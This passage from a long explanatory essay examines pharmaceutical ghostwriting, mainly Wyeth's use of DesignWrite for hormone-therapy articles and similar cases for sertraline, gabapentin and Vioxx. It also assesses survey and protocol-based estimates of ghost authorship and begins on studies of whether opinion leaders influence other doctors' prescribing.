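Wyeth's marketing staff helped to shape the articles. At a meeting in June 2000, participants discussed a paper questioning whether progestins cause breast cancer, with the Australian gynaecologist John Eden as a possible author. In a later letter to Wyeth, Senator Charles Grassley, who was investigating ghostwriting for the Senate Finance Committee, listed five Wyeth employees who had attended (Grassley, 2008). One of them, Jamie Durocher, had agreed in court that all the Wyeth attendees came from marketing, though she called this "unusual".

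The company's comments could also affect trial reports. In 2003 a DesignWrite employee told a Wyeth physician that the marketing team wanted to keep metabolic results out of the main paper on a new hormone combination because the results would cause "labeling problems" and make the paper useless for promotion. Leaving out trial results is potentially more serious than slanting a sentence in a review, because readers can look up the studies a review cites but can't easily find results a company omits. Wyeth stopped developing the combination that year.

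### Finding an author

DesignWrite said its service included recruiting a well-known expert "to lend his/her name as author". Several articles documented in the files were well under way before anyone had found the expert.

Sismondo traces one ghostwritten article in *Ghosts in the Machine*, another chapter of his book. The article was a trial report on the hormone treatment Totelle, and Wyeth had given the job of producing it to a different agency, Parthenon. The first draft, from August 2002, listed its author as "to be determined". Over the following months, three Wyeth employees commented on the text. In April 2003, a tracking report listed two medical professors and a Wyeth employee as authors, with the note "Need to contact". One of the professors later came off the list because she had formed ties with a competitor, and two Italian doctors replaced her. Sismondo found no sign that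 the outside authors had contributed to the text, and could not tell whether the professor who was replaced ever knew she had been listed as an author.

Wyeth also considered using the same draft twice. In October 1999 Gerald Burr of Wyeth told colleagues who wanted to reuse commissioned papers that they couldn't simply change the name, "but you can plagiarize the way we did when we wrote papers in college". He advised giving the new authors Mittleman's version from before the original author had modified it, because he said Wyeth owned that draft but not the published article. He attached five drafts and suggested checking with Mittleman whether the plan would annoy any of the American authors.

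Burr's advice assumes that the original author had made some changes, and that the article would still work without them.

### How much an author could change

Some authors changed almost nothing. In 2003 a DesignWrite employee wrote a 14-page outline on treating hot flashes and night sweats, with the author still "TBD". The firm sent it to Gloria Bachmann, a professor of obstetrics and gynaecology in New Jersey, who replied that it was "excellent as written". *Medical Papers by Ghostwriters Pushed Therapy* (Singer, 2009) reported that Bachmann made one correction to the first draft, and that the article appeared nearly verbatim in 2005.

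Bachmann asked for a title that mentioned evidence-based treatment options, to emphasise the use of data, and the printed title included those words. The Center for Health Journalism's *Doctors Behaving Badly* (2009) includes her emails and her comment that the draft was the best article she had come across on the topic.

Bachmann told Singer that she had played a major role, that her emails didn't reflect phone calls and meetings, and that the article expressed her own views. She had 30 years' experience in menopause research and treatment, so the last point is easy to believe. The first two are harder to check because court files contain emails and drafts but seldom conversations. The files may therefore make authors look more passive than they were.

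When an author did object, the objection appears in the files. In 2001 Mittleman invited Sandra Leiblum to co-author a review of hormones and sexuality after menopause. "The beauty of this process is that we become your postdocs!" she wrote, comparing her staff to the junior researchers who work for a professor. She promised Leiblum complete editorial control. Leiblum asked whether this meant she would be more of an "editor" than the main writer.

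Leiblum then found factual errors in the outline. She also thought it put too much weight on hormones and too little on relationships. She didn't agree to be an author until DesignWrite had made the many changes she wanted.

This is the best evidence in the files that a guest author could improve an article. Leiblum had power because DesignWrite needed her name and she could withhold it. But the article she was correcting was on a subject that suited Wyeth, whose 2003 publication plan had listed the benefits of hormones for sexual health among its messages. The published version, which she signed with Bachmann in 2004, still linked estrogen loss to changes that might lead to "lower self-esteem, poorer self-image" and less sexual desire.

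Fugh-Berman concludes that authors could generally revise articles as long as they left the marketing messages intact. In 2002, one author wanted to shorten a paper on early bone loss and make it more practical. Those at the planning meeting agreed, provided the paper still presented hormone therapy as the most cost-effective way to prevent bone loss in women entering menopause. Another author submitted a manuscript to a journal without waiting for DesignWrite. The company sent him an updated draft and reported that he would try to include its revisions.

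Koh also had some leverage. The editor who told Gutkin to cut whatever didn't help the message added that the author's own additions would probably have to stay "no matter what". In April 2001 Koh suggested adding Mittleman, the supervisor he dealt with, as a co-author. He may not have known that Gutkin, a freelancer, had been working on the manuscript before he joined. When the article came out in 2003, its acknowledgments listed Mittleman only for "editorial assistance", and Gutkin's name did not appear.

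### Submission and the referees

DesignWrite also managed submissions to journals. It prepared the figures, tables, forms and cover letter, and promised to restyle a rejected article for another journal within ten working days. When referees sent comments, DesignWrite's writers drafted the replies.

Some of these replies were combative. One referee objected to the phrase "absence of a definitive causal relationship" between estrogen therapy and breast cancer. The writer answered that the requested change "is not justified", and elsewhere told the referee that a review of the paper was not the place to criticise published studies. In another case, a ghostwriter asked the author how to answer a referee, and the author sent a slide that needed "cleaning up".

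Pfizer defends the Wyeth articles mainly by saying that they went through rigorous peer review. The replies to referees show that the referees did raise substantive objections. But the referees thought they were debating a fellow academic who had weighed the evidence, when a firm that Wyeth was paying had written both the article and the reply. Peer review can catch errors, but it wasn't designed to detect that a sponsor had chosen the conclusion beforehand.

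Thomas Stossel, a physician at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, told Callaway that Fugh-Berman had confused ghostwriting with legitimate help. He argued that medical writers assist academics just as speechwriters assist politicians. He is right that hiring a writer isn't wrong in itself, but the comparison fails in this case because DesignWrite worked for Wyeth rather than for the academics. A politician's speechwriter works for the politician, and everyone knows that politicians use speechwriters.

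### What Wyeth paid and what the authors gained

DesignWrite charged Wyeth $20,000, and later $25,000, for a review article, whether or not a journal published it. Four reports on trials of low-dose Prempro also cost $25,000 each, and a conference abstract cost $4,000. For $10,000, DesignWrite would edit a manuscript that an author or another agency had written, so Wyeth could have bought editorial help for academics at half the price of a finished article or less.

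Fifty articles at $25,000 each come to $1.25 million. Sales of Premarin and Prempro reached nearly $2 billion in 2001, or about $1.25 million every six hours. Writing was a cheap part of the marketing, although the estimate leaves out the cost of Wyeth's own staff, meetings and reprints.

Fugh-Berman found no evidence that authors received money for signing. They gained a publication for far less work than writing one themselves. Michelle Warren, a Columbia professor, signed a 2004 article comparing hormone therapies and said DesignWrite had searched the literature for it. "It's too much work. I am not getting paid for it," she told the *New York Times* (Singer, 2009, *Senator Moves to Stop Scientific Ghostwriting*). Warren said she had contributed in calls and meetings, and that leaving out the writers' affiliations and payment had been a mistake.

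An author who was not paid for an article could still have financial ties to Wyeth. Warren held a professorship named after the company. The epidemiologist Trudy Bush, first author of another article that DesignWrite staff had worked on, disclosed in print that Wyeth had paid her for speaking. Her article also included thanks to three people for their assistance, but not the names of their employers.

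Because no one paid for the signature, readers might learn nothing from a disclosure about the author's own income. Bachmann's article on hot flashes stated that "the author has no connection to any companies or products mentioned". This was misleading even if she had received no money, because Wyeth had paid for the draft she signed.

### The breast-health supplement

A supplement is a separate issue that carries a journal's name and that a company often pays for. DesignWrite told Wyeth that supplements let a company tailor its message better, and that sales representatives could hand out reprints. The supplement Fugh-Berman documents most fully is *Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Breast Health*, which came out with the journal *Women's Health in Primary Care* in October 2001.

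It began with an "Expert Forum" in Philadelphia that April. Wyeth and DesignWrite invited the speakers, assigned their topics and gave them a packet of reading. The agenda already listed the messages the talks were meant to convey, including that the evidence linking hormone therapy to breast cancer was weak and that the progestin in Prempro did not increase the risk. DesignWrite then turned the speakers' slides into articles, at $25,000 each.

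A surviving outline of the supplement shows what the planners wanted and can be compared with what doctors read. Leon Speroff signed an article on whether hormones cause breast cancer, and Philip DiSaia signed one on giving estrogen to women who had already had the disease.

| Article | Planned message | Published text |
|---|---|---|
| Speroff | Recent studies suggest "the possibility of a slightly increased risk" | If there is an increased risk, it "must be small" |
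| Speroff | Results "are not consistent or uniform" | Recent studies "continue the pattern of inconsistency" |
| Speroff | Cover mortality and "more treatable tumors" | Even studies that find a risk "suggest, paradoxically, a better outcome" |
| DiSaia | Estrogen after breast cancer "does not appear to increase risk of recurrence" | Hormone therapy after diagnosis "does not negatively affect breast cancer recurrence or survival" |
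| DiSaia | Review the evidence from pregnancy | Higher estrogen levels in pregnancy do not worsen the prognosis |

Despite the match, Speroff and DiSaia may have agreed with everything they signed. Wyeth could have invited them because they already held these views. But some of the wording was older than the forum. According to the outline for Speroff's article, the studies, taken together, "fail to provide definitive evidence" that hormones cause breast cancer. A ghostwritten article under another doctor's name had used the same five words in 1998. To someone who read both articles, two experts would have appeared to reach the same conclusion independently.

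By then, Durocher was commenting on drafts for Wyeth's marketing department. She suggested that the introduction "unobtrusively acknowledge the conflict of recent years". For the patient handout, she proposed adding that women on hormones who develop cancer have a less virulent form. The printed handout said that such women tended to have smaller, less aggressive tumours. The supplement nevertheless described Wyeth's money as an "unrestricted educational grant" and did not mention DesignWrite.

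Doctors could also earn continuing education credit by taking a test on the supplement. One question asked why doctors had traditionally avoided hormone therapy in breast cancer survivors. The answer that best fits the text is that they relied on an "unsubstantiated hypothesis" that the therapy would activate dormant malignant cells. The University of Wisconsin, which accredited the course, said it had no record of the expected answers, so Fugh-Berman inferred them from the articles.

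Wyeth paid $413,140.60 for the meeting, the supplement and the accreditation, and the journal mailed the supplement to 128,000 physicians, which works out to about $3.23 per physician. At that rate, the $500 that Wyeth paid Daniel Carlat to give one lunchtime talk would have covered about 155 doctors. Carlat spoke to his audience in person, whereas nobody knows how many physicians read the supplement.

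### What the trials found

The Women's Health Initiative, a large US government-funded trial in healthy women, reported its results on Prempro in July 2002, nine months after the supplement came out. Hormone therapy reduced fractures, but it increased the risk of breast cancer and stroke and did not prevent heart disease.

The supplement appeared before the trial's results were reported, so it cannot fairly be blamed for contradicting them. Speroff's article even noted "the absence of results from large, randomized clinical trials". The trial later confirmed the benefit for bones, and because it enrolled healthy women, it did not test DiSaia's advice for breast cancer survivors. But the supplement gave doctors a reassuring reading of uncertain evidence on a risk that turned out to be real.

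There was less excuse on heart disease. In 1998 a randomised trial called HERS had found that hormones did not prevent heart attacks and similar events in women who already had heart disease, though whether they protected healthy women was still an open question in 2001. The patient handout said hormones "may decrease" women's risk of heart disease and Alzheimer's disease, among other conditions. Later analyses of the Women's Health Initiative found more dementia among older women taking hormones.

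DesignWrite kept producing articles after July 2002, but their messages changed. Wyeth's 2003 plan emphasised quality of life, skin and sexual health, and recommended presenting risks as "class effects" shared by every hormone therapy. Warren's 2004 article accordingly said that the trial's findings on risks and benefits applied to all such products, which made switching from Prempro to a rival seem pointless.

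Eden's article on progestins appeared in May 2003, almost three years after the marketing meeting and ten months after the trial linked a pill containing a progestin to breast cancer. It still described the evidence from population studies as inconsistent. Bachmann's article called hormones the "gold standard" for hot flashes, and doctors do still prescribe them for severe symptoms. Doctors could not have told from either article that Wyeth had paid for the draft.

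## How widespread was ghostwriting beyond one company?

In January 1999 Current Medical Directions, a medical communications company in New York, prepared a progress report for Pfizer on 85 articles about the antidepressant sertraline. Some had already appeared in journals. Others had a first draft, but their authors were still "to be determined", as with several of Wyeth's articles.

Lawsuits also exposed company files on gabapentin and the painkiller rofecoxib, which are good evidence that Wyeth was not the only company to buy articles in this way. It is much harder to say how common the practice was. Some researchers have looked for missing authors by comparing trial protocols with published papers, and others have surveyed authors. Their estimates range from 8% to 91%, depending mostly on what they counted.

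### Sertraline

The psychiatrist David Healy and Dinah Cattell (2003) obtained the sertraline report through legal proceedings. They found published versions of 55 of its 85 articles, dated between 1998 and early 2001. For comparison, they searched two medical databases for other 1998 articles about treating patients with sertraline and found 41.

| | Articles on the agency's list | Other articles |
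|---|---|---|
| Number | 55 (1998 to early 2001) | 41 (1998 only) |
| Average length | 10.7 pages | 3.4 pages |
| Average number of authors | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| Publications in Medline per academic author | 70 | 37 |
| Citations per article (1998 articles only) | 20.2 | 3.7, or 7.7 without letters |

Twenty of the agency's articles came out in 1998, half as many as in the other group. Based on the averages in the table, those 20 still received well over twice as many citations as all the others combined.

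This comparison favors the agency because 16 of the 41 other articles were letters, while its own list included 25 clinical trials. Doctors cite trials more than letters, regardless of who wrote them. Even without the letters, the other articles averaged well under half as many citations as the agency's. Healy and Cattell thought prominent authors and prestigious journals helped explain the gap. The agency's academics had published about twice as much as the other authors, and one of them signed 12 of the 55 articles. But the data can't separate the effect of an author's fame from the effect of the type of article.

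All 25 trials on the agency's list favoured Pfizer. In the other group, 18 articles reported good results for sertraline, 20 reported bad ones and three were ambiguous. Most of the bad ones described side effects, which doctors often report in letters, so the difference in tone partly reflects the type of article. It is harder to explain what the agency's articles left out. Six of them dealt with children and adolescents, and together they mentioned one suicidal act, although six had occurred on sertraline among the young patients whose data they drew on.

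Healy and Cattell could not say exactly how many of the 55 articles were ghostwritten. They sorted the articles by whether the authors were likely to be free to share the raw data, not by who wrote the first draft. According to the report, 23 of the original 85 may have started inside a communications agency. Of the 55 published articles, 13 showed no sign of a company author or agency writing, and only two acknowledged help from a writer who was not an author. Pfizer's agency was tracking all 55, but probably a good deal fewer were ghostwritten.

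Healy and Cattell also thought agency writing probably improved the prose and got more trial results into print than busy senior clinicians would have managed alone.

### Gabapentin

Parke-Davis, which sold gabapentin as Neurontin before Pfizer took over the company in 2000, paid medical education companies $13,375 to $18,000 per article. This included a $1,000 honorarium for the doctor or pharmacist who signed the article, which Wyeth's authors apparently did not get. The figures come from Steinman and colleagues' study of the gabapentin files, which *The Stealth Marketing of Neurontin* (2006) quotes at length.

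One agency offered Parke-Davis a set of 12 articles, each with a topic, a title, a target journal and a list of possible authors from whom Parke-Davis would choose. The agency promised "a consistent message" on dosing and emerging unapproved uses. Parke-Davis asked the authors to prepare these articles themselves. In another case, the agency had searched the literature for an author and offered to help him find suitable cases, analyse the data or write the manuscript. Six of seven articles that Steinman's team checked did not disclose the honorarium. The files are stronger evidence of planning and undisclosed payment than of ghostwriting in the strict sense.

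Better evidence of ghostwriting came from a later lawsuit, in which consumers and health insurers accused Pfizer of fraud. For *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases* (2012), Vedula, Goldman and colleagues examined more than 20,000 pages on the marketing of gabapentin for migraine, bipolar disorder and two kinds of pain. They studied 20 company trials, 12 of which had led to a publication.

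Before running the trials, Parke-Davis and Pfizer had compared the profits from two plans: an "indication strategy" of seeking FDA approval for the new use, and a "publication strategy" of running trials and spreading the results through medical journals without seeking approval. A 1996 assessment of the migraine market recommended publishing the results, "if positive", rather than seeking approval, because the patent would be close to expiring by the time the company could apply.

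Under a 2002 procedure for manuscripts from Pfizer's foreign affiliates, a firm called Medical Action Communications wrote the manuscript and sent it to the authors for approval. Marketing and medical staff coordinated each article, and a company committee checked that it agreed with current product messages.

Vedula and colleagues follow one trial, Study 945-224, through this system. An internal report of February 2000 recorded that gabapentin had failed in the trial. Pfizer did not submit a manuscript until March 2002, and two journals rejected it, with referees raising concerns about the methods and about company bias. Meanwhile, in November 2001, the agency Medical Action Communications had drafted a review of gabapentin doses for nerve pain and a list of its key messages. The review, published in 2003, pooled data from five company trials, including the failed one that referees had questioned,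 and concluded that gabapentin worked. The printed article did not mention the agency.

Both gabapentin studies have close links to the plaintiffs. In the abstract of *Narrative review* (2006), Steinman's team warn that the available documents might give an incomplete picture because the plaintiff had submitted most of them. Three of the team's four researchers had been unpaid expert witnesses for the plaintiff, according to UCSF's *Drug company documents, now on web, reveal hidden marketing campaign* (2006). Thomas Greene, whose law firm represented the plaintiff, gave seed money for the public archive of the documents and was later one of Vedula's co-authors. These links affect which emails and invoices reached the archive and what the researchers looked for, though they don't make the documents less genuine.

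### Rofecoxib and Merck's reply

Merck withdrew rofecoxib (Vioxx) in September 2004 because of its risk to the heart, and thousands of patients sued. Joseph Ross and colleagues (2008) searched the files from the lawsuits and published their analysis of about 250 documents in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*).

Ross's team examined 20 early trial papers. In 16 of them, an academic appeared as first author although an internal document named a Merck employee as the author of the first draft. The team also listed 72 review articles, of which 50 had a single academic author and only half disclosed a financial link to Merck. Academics received $750 to $2,500 for putting their names to reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants*.

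*JAMA* had itself published one of the articles in question, a 2002 paper comparing Vioxx with two competitors' drugs for knee pain. Staff at Scientific Therapeutics, a New Jersey firm, had written the first draft. *JAMA*'s editor, Catherine DeAngelis, acknowledged that the journal had been fooled by the manuscript and that editors shared the blame, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *JAMA articles say Merck used Vioxx ghostwriters* (2008).

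Merck said many of the statements in *JAMA* were "false" or "misleading" or lacked context. It complained that consultants to the plaintiffs' lawyers had done the analysis and that nobody had asked for its side before publication. Its research president, Peter Kim, said the trial papers' outside authors were "intimately involved in the studies".

Merck had a point about the conflict of interest. Five of the six people who wrote the two critical articles in that issue of *JAMA* had been paid consultants to people suing Merck, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck’s use of ghostwriters criticized*. But *JAMA* disclosed this, and other people could look up the documents. Kim's reply on authorship covers only the trial papers, not the reviews. It also addresses a slightly different charge, since a doctor can be deeply involved in a trial but have little to do with writing the paper.

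The most disputed case was a trial of whether Vioxx could delay Alzheimer's disease. An early version of the paper listed only Merck scientists as authors, but the published version put the outside researchers Leon Thal, Steven Ferris and Louis Kirby ahead of them. Thal had died in a plane crash by the time Ross's article appeared, but the other two and a colleague wrote to *JAMA* to object. *No Denying the Haunting of the Medical Literature* (2008) quotes their letter. They said that Thal conceived and designed the study, Ferris sat on the committee that confirmed the diagnoses, and Kirby enrolled 109 patients. All three had reviewed the statistical report and helped to revise the paper. But they agreed that Merck's staff had written the first draft in August 2003, a month before the company formally asked them to be authors.

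Ross and colleagues replied that they had compared Merck's draft with the published article and found only minor changes in wording and organisation, as Howard Brody relates in *The Latest Of-All-the-Nerve Award* (2008).

Both accounts can be true. Merck's drafters remained co-authors, so the paper was not ghostwritten in the strict sense. By their own account, the three outsiders may well have met the authorship criteria too. But readers assume that the first author led the writing, which was not true of this paper. Many of the 16 trial papers may be similar, with Merck's writers named but listed where readers would pay them less attention.

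Ross's list of reviews is weaker evidence. A writer in The Rheumatologist searched the public database and confirmed some examples of ghostwriting. The writer then looked up several rheumatologists whose articles were on the list. For one, the only document was an old grant application to a different drug company that cited the doctor's article. For another, neither the name nor the article's title returned any results. Four reviews by the gastroenterologist Hawkey had appeared in a Merck publication status report, but he objected that journals and publishers had invited them independently and that he had only asked Merck for information in the usual way.

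KFF Health News's summary said Merck had hired companies to write all 72 reviews. That is an overstatement, because the title of Ross's table describes articles that Merck had discussed internally before publication, with an outside academic proposed as an author. Hawkey's complaint is also relevant to the sertraline study, which began with a similar status report, because a company may track an article about its drug without having written it.

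Ross's finding about who drafted the trial papers holds up reasonably well, since the named authors who objected did not dispute it. The number of ghostwritten reviews is uncertain, and it was unfair to publish doctors' names in such a list without first asking them.

### Fen-phen, Lexapro and the agencies

There is less evidence about other drugs. In the 1990s Wyeth hired the publisher Excerpta Medica to produce ten articles on treating obesity, while it was selling part of the diet-drug combination fen-phen. Journals had published two of them when Wyeth withdrew its diet drugs in 1997. This case involves a different product but the same company, so it does little to show that other companies did the same.

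In its marketing plan for the antidepressant Lexapro for the 2004 financial year, which a US Senate committee later released, Forest Laboratories proposed putting messages about the drug into articles "developed by (or ghostwritten for)" opinion leaders. The plan doesn't prove that anyone wrote the articles, but it does suggest that Forest's marketing staff considered ghostwriting ordinary enough to mention in a budget document.

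Ross told American Medical News that Merck was unlikely to be the only company doing this (*Studies suggest drugmaker skewed clinical trial reports*, 2008). Steinman and his colleague Seth Landefeld went further, calling the gabapentin campaign typical of the industry, according to UCSF (2009). One company's files can't establish that. A better argument is that Pfizer, Merck, Parke-Davis and Wyeth all bought articles from outside firms, which sold the same service to any company that would pay. Such firms could hardly have survived on one or two unusual clients, though many of their articles may have acknowledged their help properly.

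### Comparing protocols with papers

To estimate how common ghostwriting is, researchers need a sample of articles that nobody chose because of a scandal. For *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials* (2007), Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues used trials from Denmark. An ethics committee must approve every trial there, and it keeps the protocol, the document that describes in advance how the trial will run. The researchers started with 274 randomised trials that the committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994 and 1995. Only 102 had led to a publication, and 56 of those had industry support. Excluding the 12 that academics had initiated left 44 trials, all but one of them started by multinational drug companies.

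Two people then read the documents independently and noted who had done what. They counted a trial as having a ghost author if someone who wrote the protocol, analysed the data or wrote the manuscript was not named in the published paper as an author, as a member of a study group or writing committee, or in the acknowledgements.

By this definition, 33 of the 44 trials (75%) had a ghost author. With so few trials, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 87%. When the team also counted people who were thanked in a paper but not listed as authors, the number rose to 40 (91%).

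These percentages don't measure ghostwriting, though they are often quoted as if they did. In 31 of the trials, the ghosts that the team identified were statisticians. The protocols never mentioned medical writers, and only four papers acknowledged one, so the researchers had almost no way of finding a hidden writer and thought they had probably missed some. Ghostwriters could therefore have drafted close to 75% of these papers, or far fewer.

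The missing statisticians matter because the person who analyses a large trial decides much of what the paper can say, and leaving out the company's statistician hides how much the company did. Only three of the 44 papers listed a statistician as an author. By contrast, in a survey of authors who had submitted manuscripts to two general medical journals, statisticians and similar experts who had contributed significantly became authors 86% of the time. That survey covered mostly other kinds of study and relied on authors' own accounts, but the gap is very large.

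At least 28 of the 44 papers listed a company employee as an author. Readers of those papers would have known that the company took part, but not that it had also analysed the data.

### Asking the authors

Surveys can cover far more articles than a search through protocols. Annette Flanagin and colleagues (1998) surveyed corresponding authors of articles published in six medical journals in 1996, and 69% replied. Of 809 articles, 19% had an honorary author and about 11% had a ghost author. Gøtzsche and colleagues report the share with a ghost author as 13%, perhaps because they counted articles with both kinds of author twice.

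Joseph Wislar and colleagues (2011) repeated the survey for articles published in 2008 in six leading journals, three of which had been in the earlier survey. Seventy per cent of authors replied. The share of articles with honorary authors had hardly changed, at 17.6%, while the share with ghost authors had fallen to 7.9%. The fall is encouraging, but half the journals were different, and authors may have become more careful about what they admitted. Ghost authors were about twice as common in research articles (11.9%) as in reviews (6.0%), which is unexpected given how keen companies were on reviews in the court files.

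One explanation is that Flanagin and Wislar counted unnamed writers together with anyone else who had earned authorship but was not named. A junior researcher whom a professor leaves off a paper is a ghost author by this definition, and research projects have more junior researchers than reviews do. Ghost authorship can also occur where no company is involved. A similar survey of 362 reviews from Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, found ghost authors in 11%. Most of them were members of Cochrane's editorial teams who had done enough work to deserve authorship.

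Respondents also had reason to be discreet. A corresponding author who had signed an agency's manuscript could lie or throw the questionnaire away, and either would make the estimate too low, though by how much is unclear. Dishonesty may not explain all of the difference between Flanagin's figure and the 75% from Denmark, because Flanagin's sample included editorials and academic research as well as company trials. An author who had never dealt with the statisticians might also not have thought of them as omitted authors.

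### Why three estimates of honorary authorship differ

Researchers have surveyed honorary authorship more often than ghostwriting. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* (Meursinge Reynders, ter Riet and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 19 of these surveys. Each survey asked researchers about one article they had published, but the wording of the questions differed.

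| What the researchers had to say about their co-authors | Surveys | Respondents | Articles with an honorary author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether any had contributed too little to be an author, with no criteria given | 6 | 2,758 | 26% |
| The same, with the ICMJE criteria in mind | 11 | 4,272 | 18% |
| Whether any had done only certain minor tasks, which the surveyors then checked against the criteria | 15 | 5,111 | 51% |

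The 51% is so much higher mainly because respondents did not have to accuse anyone. They reported, for example, that a colleague had only obtained the funding, recruited patients and approved the manuscript, and the surveyors decided that this fell short of authorship. Many respondents presumably regarded such a colleague as a legitimate author.

The list may also have wrongly counted some people who deserved authorship. "Reviewing the manuscript" was one of the minor tasks, but the ICMJE accepts critical review as part of the requirements for authorship. Recruiting patients was another, and a researcher could reasonably call that acquiring data. Neither would be enough alone, but a colleague who did both might have a fair claim to authorship. The figure was 22% in a survey that used a different list and asked about co-authors who had performed only one function. That survey covered Cochrane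 reviews, so the list may not be the only reason for the lower number.

It is less obvious why people found fewer honorary authors once they had the criteria in mind, since the criteria are strict. But they contain vague words such as "substantial" and "critically", which a generous respondent can interpret loosely. Someone without criteria may instead think of the colleague who did much less work than everyone else. The difference may also come partly from the samples, because the researchers combined different sets of surveys for the two figures, and three of the six surveys behind the 26% were in radiology.

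Meursinge Reynders and colleagues treat all three numbers with caution. In all but two of the surveys, fewer than half the people contacted replied. The team rated their confidence in every result as low or critically low, and the certainty of the evidence for all three combined estimates as very low. They found that the task-based rate fell by about 1.3% a year between 2011 and 2021, but the decline was barely statistically significant.

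Even a perfect survey of this kind would provide little information about drug companies. Professor Clark, the head of department who never saw the draft of the invented migraine review, would count as an honorary author, but so would someone in the same position whose department had never taken a company's money. No question would cover Brown, who wrote the article. Professor Adams might not be counted either, because the questions are about co-authors and Adams would probably be the one answering them. A review with a single author, like 50 of the 72 on Ross's list, has no co-authors to ask about.

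### Why the present rate is unknown

A reliable rate would require a representative sample of articles and an accurate record of who wrote each one. Researchers have had only one or the other. Flanagin and Wislar had a representative sample but relied on what authors reported. Researchers who studied court files could often see who had written a draft, but their sample was limited to articles that came up in lawsuits.

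Much of the evidence is also old. The rofecoxib documents date mainly from 1996 to 2004, and half of the Danish papers had appeared by 1999. Gøtzsche and colleagues argued that little had changed since then, because company protocols from 2004 restricted academics' right to publish in much the same way as those from 1994 and 1995. That was a reasonable inference in 2007, but it isn't evidence about practice two decades later. The searches for the 2024 review ran until January 2023, but the surveys it covers are about honorary authors.

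Court files cover only drugs that led to lawsuits. Lawyers then select the documents that help their case, and researchers study only those that interest them. In *Ghosts in the Machine*, Sismondo notes that researchers closely studied a clinical trial of the antidepressant citalopram in children because decisions about how to present its results had made it part of a lawsuit.

This selection favours the worst cases, so the share of ghostwritten articles in an archive is not a sound estimate for medicine as a whole. Court files can also miss bad cases, because a company that settles early may never have to release its files, and some agencies reportedly erased a document's editing history before submitting it.

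Court files are much better at showing how a particular company worked than how common ghostwriting was. An email in which an agency sends a finished draft to an author proves what happened to that article, whatever the lawyer who found it hoped to show. The files prove that several competing companies bought drafts from agencies and arranged for academics to sign them. To work out the rate of ghostwriting for even one of these companies, someone would also have to count all the articles on its drug and find out who wrote the rest.

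Gøtzsche and colleagues proposed that protocols should name the statisticians and authors in advance and that companies should publish the protocols. Anyone could then repeat the Danish comparison on recent trials. The comparison would still miss writers the company hired after the trial ended, and it would not work for reviews and commentaries, which usually have no trial protocol.

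## Did opinion leaders change what other doctors prescribed?

The best studies suggest that opinion leaders did change what some other doctors prescribed. For example, after a company paid a doctor a large speaking or consulting fee related to a new blood thinner, each of that doctor's close colleagues prescribed about 2% more of the drug. This is a small change for any one colleague, but the paid doctors had about sixty colleagues each.

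It took researchers decades to produce estimates like this.

### Why influence is hard to measure

Suppose two cardiologists who often have lunch together both start prescribing a new drug in March. One may have persuaded the other, but the same sales representative may have visited both. They may treat similar patients, or have become friends partly because they both like trying new drugs. Even if one did influence the other, prescription records don't show who influenced whom.

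The sociologist Max Weber gave a simpler example. When it starts to rain, people in the street put up their umbrellas at about the same time, but they are reacting to the rain, not to each other.

Drug marketing makes the problem worse, because the colleagues of the heavy prescribers whom companies recruit may well have similar habits.

### Tetracycline

James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel published a Pfizer-funded study of how doctors took up tetracycline in 1957. Interviewers had asked doctors in four small Illinois cities which colleagues they discussed medicine with and which they asked for advice. Prescription records showed when each of 125 doctors first prescribed the drug. The study became a standard example of an innovation spreading from person to person.

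Their analysis left out advertising. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) reports that Lederle, which launched the first tetracycline product, Achromycin, in November 1953, had budgeted for 105 mailings to every physician in the United States in the first year, or about two a week. Lederle also advertised heavily in medical journals and sent representatives to doctors' offices. "We swamped them with Achromycin," one representative said.

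Van den Bulte and Lilien estimated each doctor's chance of starting to prescribe tetracycline in a given month. When they left out advertising, as earlier researchers had, the estimated odds of starting were two to three times as high for a doctor with the maximum exposure to colleagues who had adopted the drug as for a doctor with none. When they added the number of advertising pages that Lederle and its competitors had bought in three medical magazines, the effect of colleagues was no longer statistically significant, whichever of four ways they measured it.

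This doesn't prove that colleagues had no influence. The advertising figures changed from month to month but were the same for every doctor, and Lederle's advertising built up at about the same pace as the number of adopters. With only 121 doctors in the final analysis, it is hard to separate the effect of advertising from that of colleagues. Van den Bulte and Lilien also acknowledge that advertising might make doctors aware of a drug and colleagues might then help persuade them. The original interviews suggest something like this. Of 87 adopters, 52% first heard of tetracycline from a sales representative and only 10% from a colleague. But 28% named a colleague as their last source before adopting it, compared with 5% who named a representative.

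Others had already found weak effects in the same data. Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, asked whether doctors followed the people they talked to or copied rivals in a similar position, and found a rather small effect.

Doctors also had little reason to ask a colleague's opinion of tetracycline. It resembled antibiotics they already used but had fewer side effects, and they could soon tell whether it worked.

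### A riskier drug

In *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente (2011) studied a harder decision, whether to prescribe a new drug for a chronic and potentially fatal viral infection when specialists were unsure which treatment worked best in the long run. Doctors in San Francisco, Los Angeles and New York named the colleagues they discussed the disease with or referred patients to. The manufacturer supplied its records of sales calls to each doctor, which were a much better measure of marketing than magazine pages.

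Of 185 doctors, 65 prescribed the drug within 17 months. Doctors were more likely to start if the colleagues they had named prescribed it heavily, even after the researchers accounted for sales calls and for anything that affected all the doctors in a given month. Having colleagues who had only tried the drug made no detectable difference.

Doctors who considered themselves leaders responded less to their colleagues. The correlation between how influential doctors thought they were and how often others named them was only 0.32, so a company that looks for opinion leaders by asking doctors about their own influence would miss many of them.

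The study is small, and only one of its three measures of colleagues' behaviour showed an effect. But studies of other places and drugs also found that doctors influence one another. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, by Manchanda, Xie and Youn (2008), found that both marketing and nearby colleagues affected whether Manhattan doctors adopted a drug. It estimated the social multiplier of marketing, the extra response that comes from doctors influencing each other, at about 11%.

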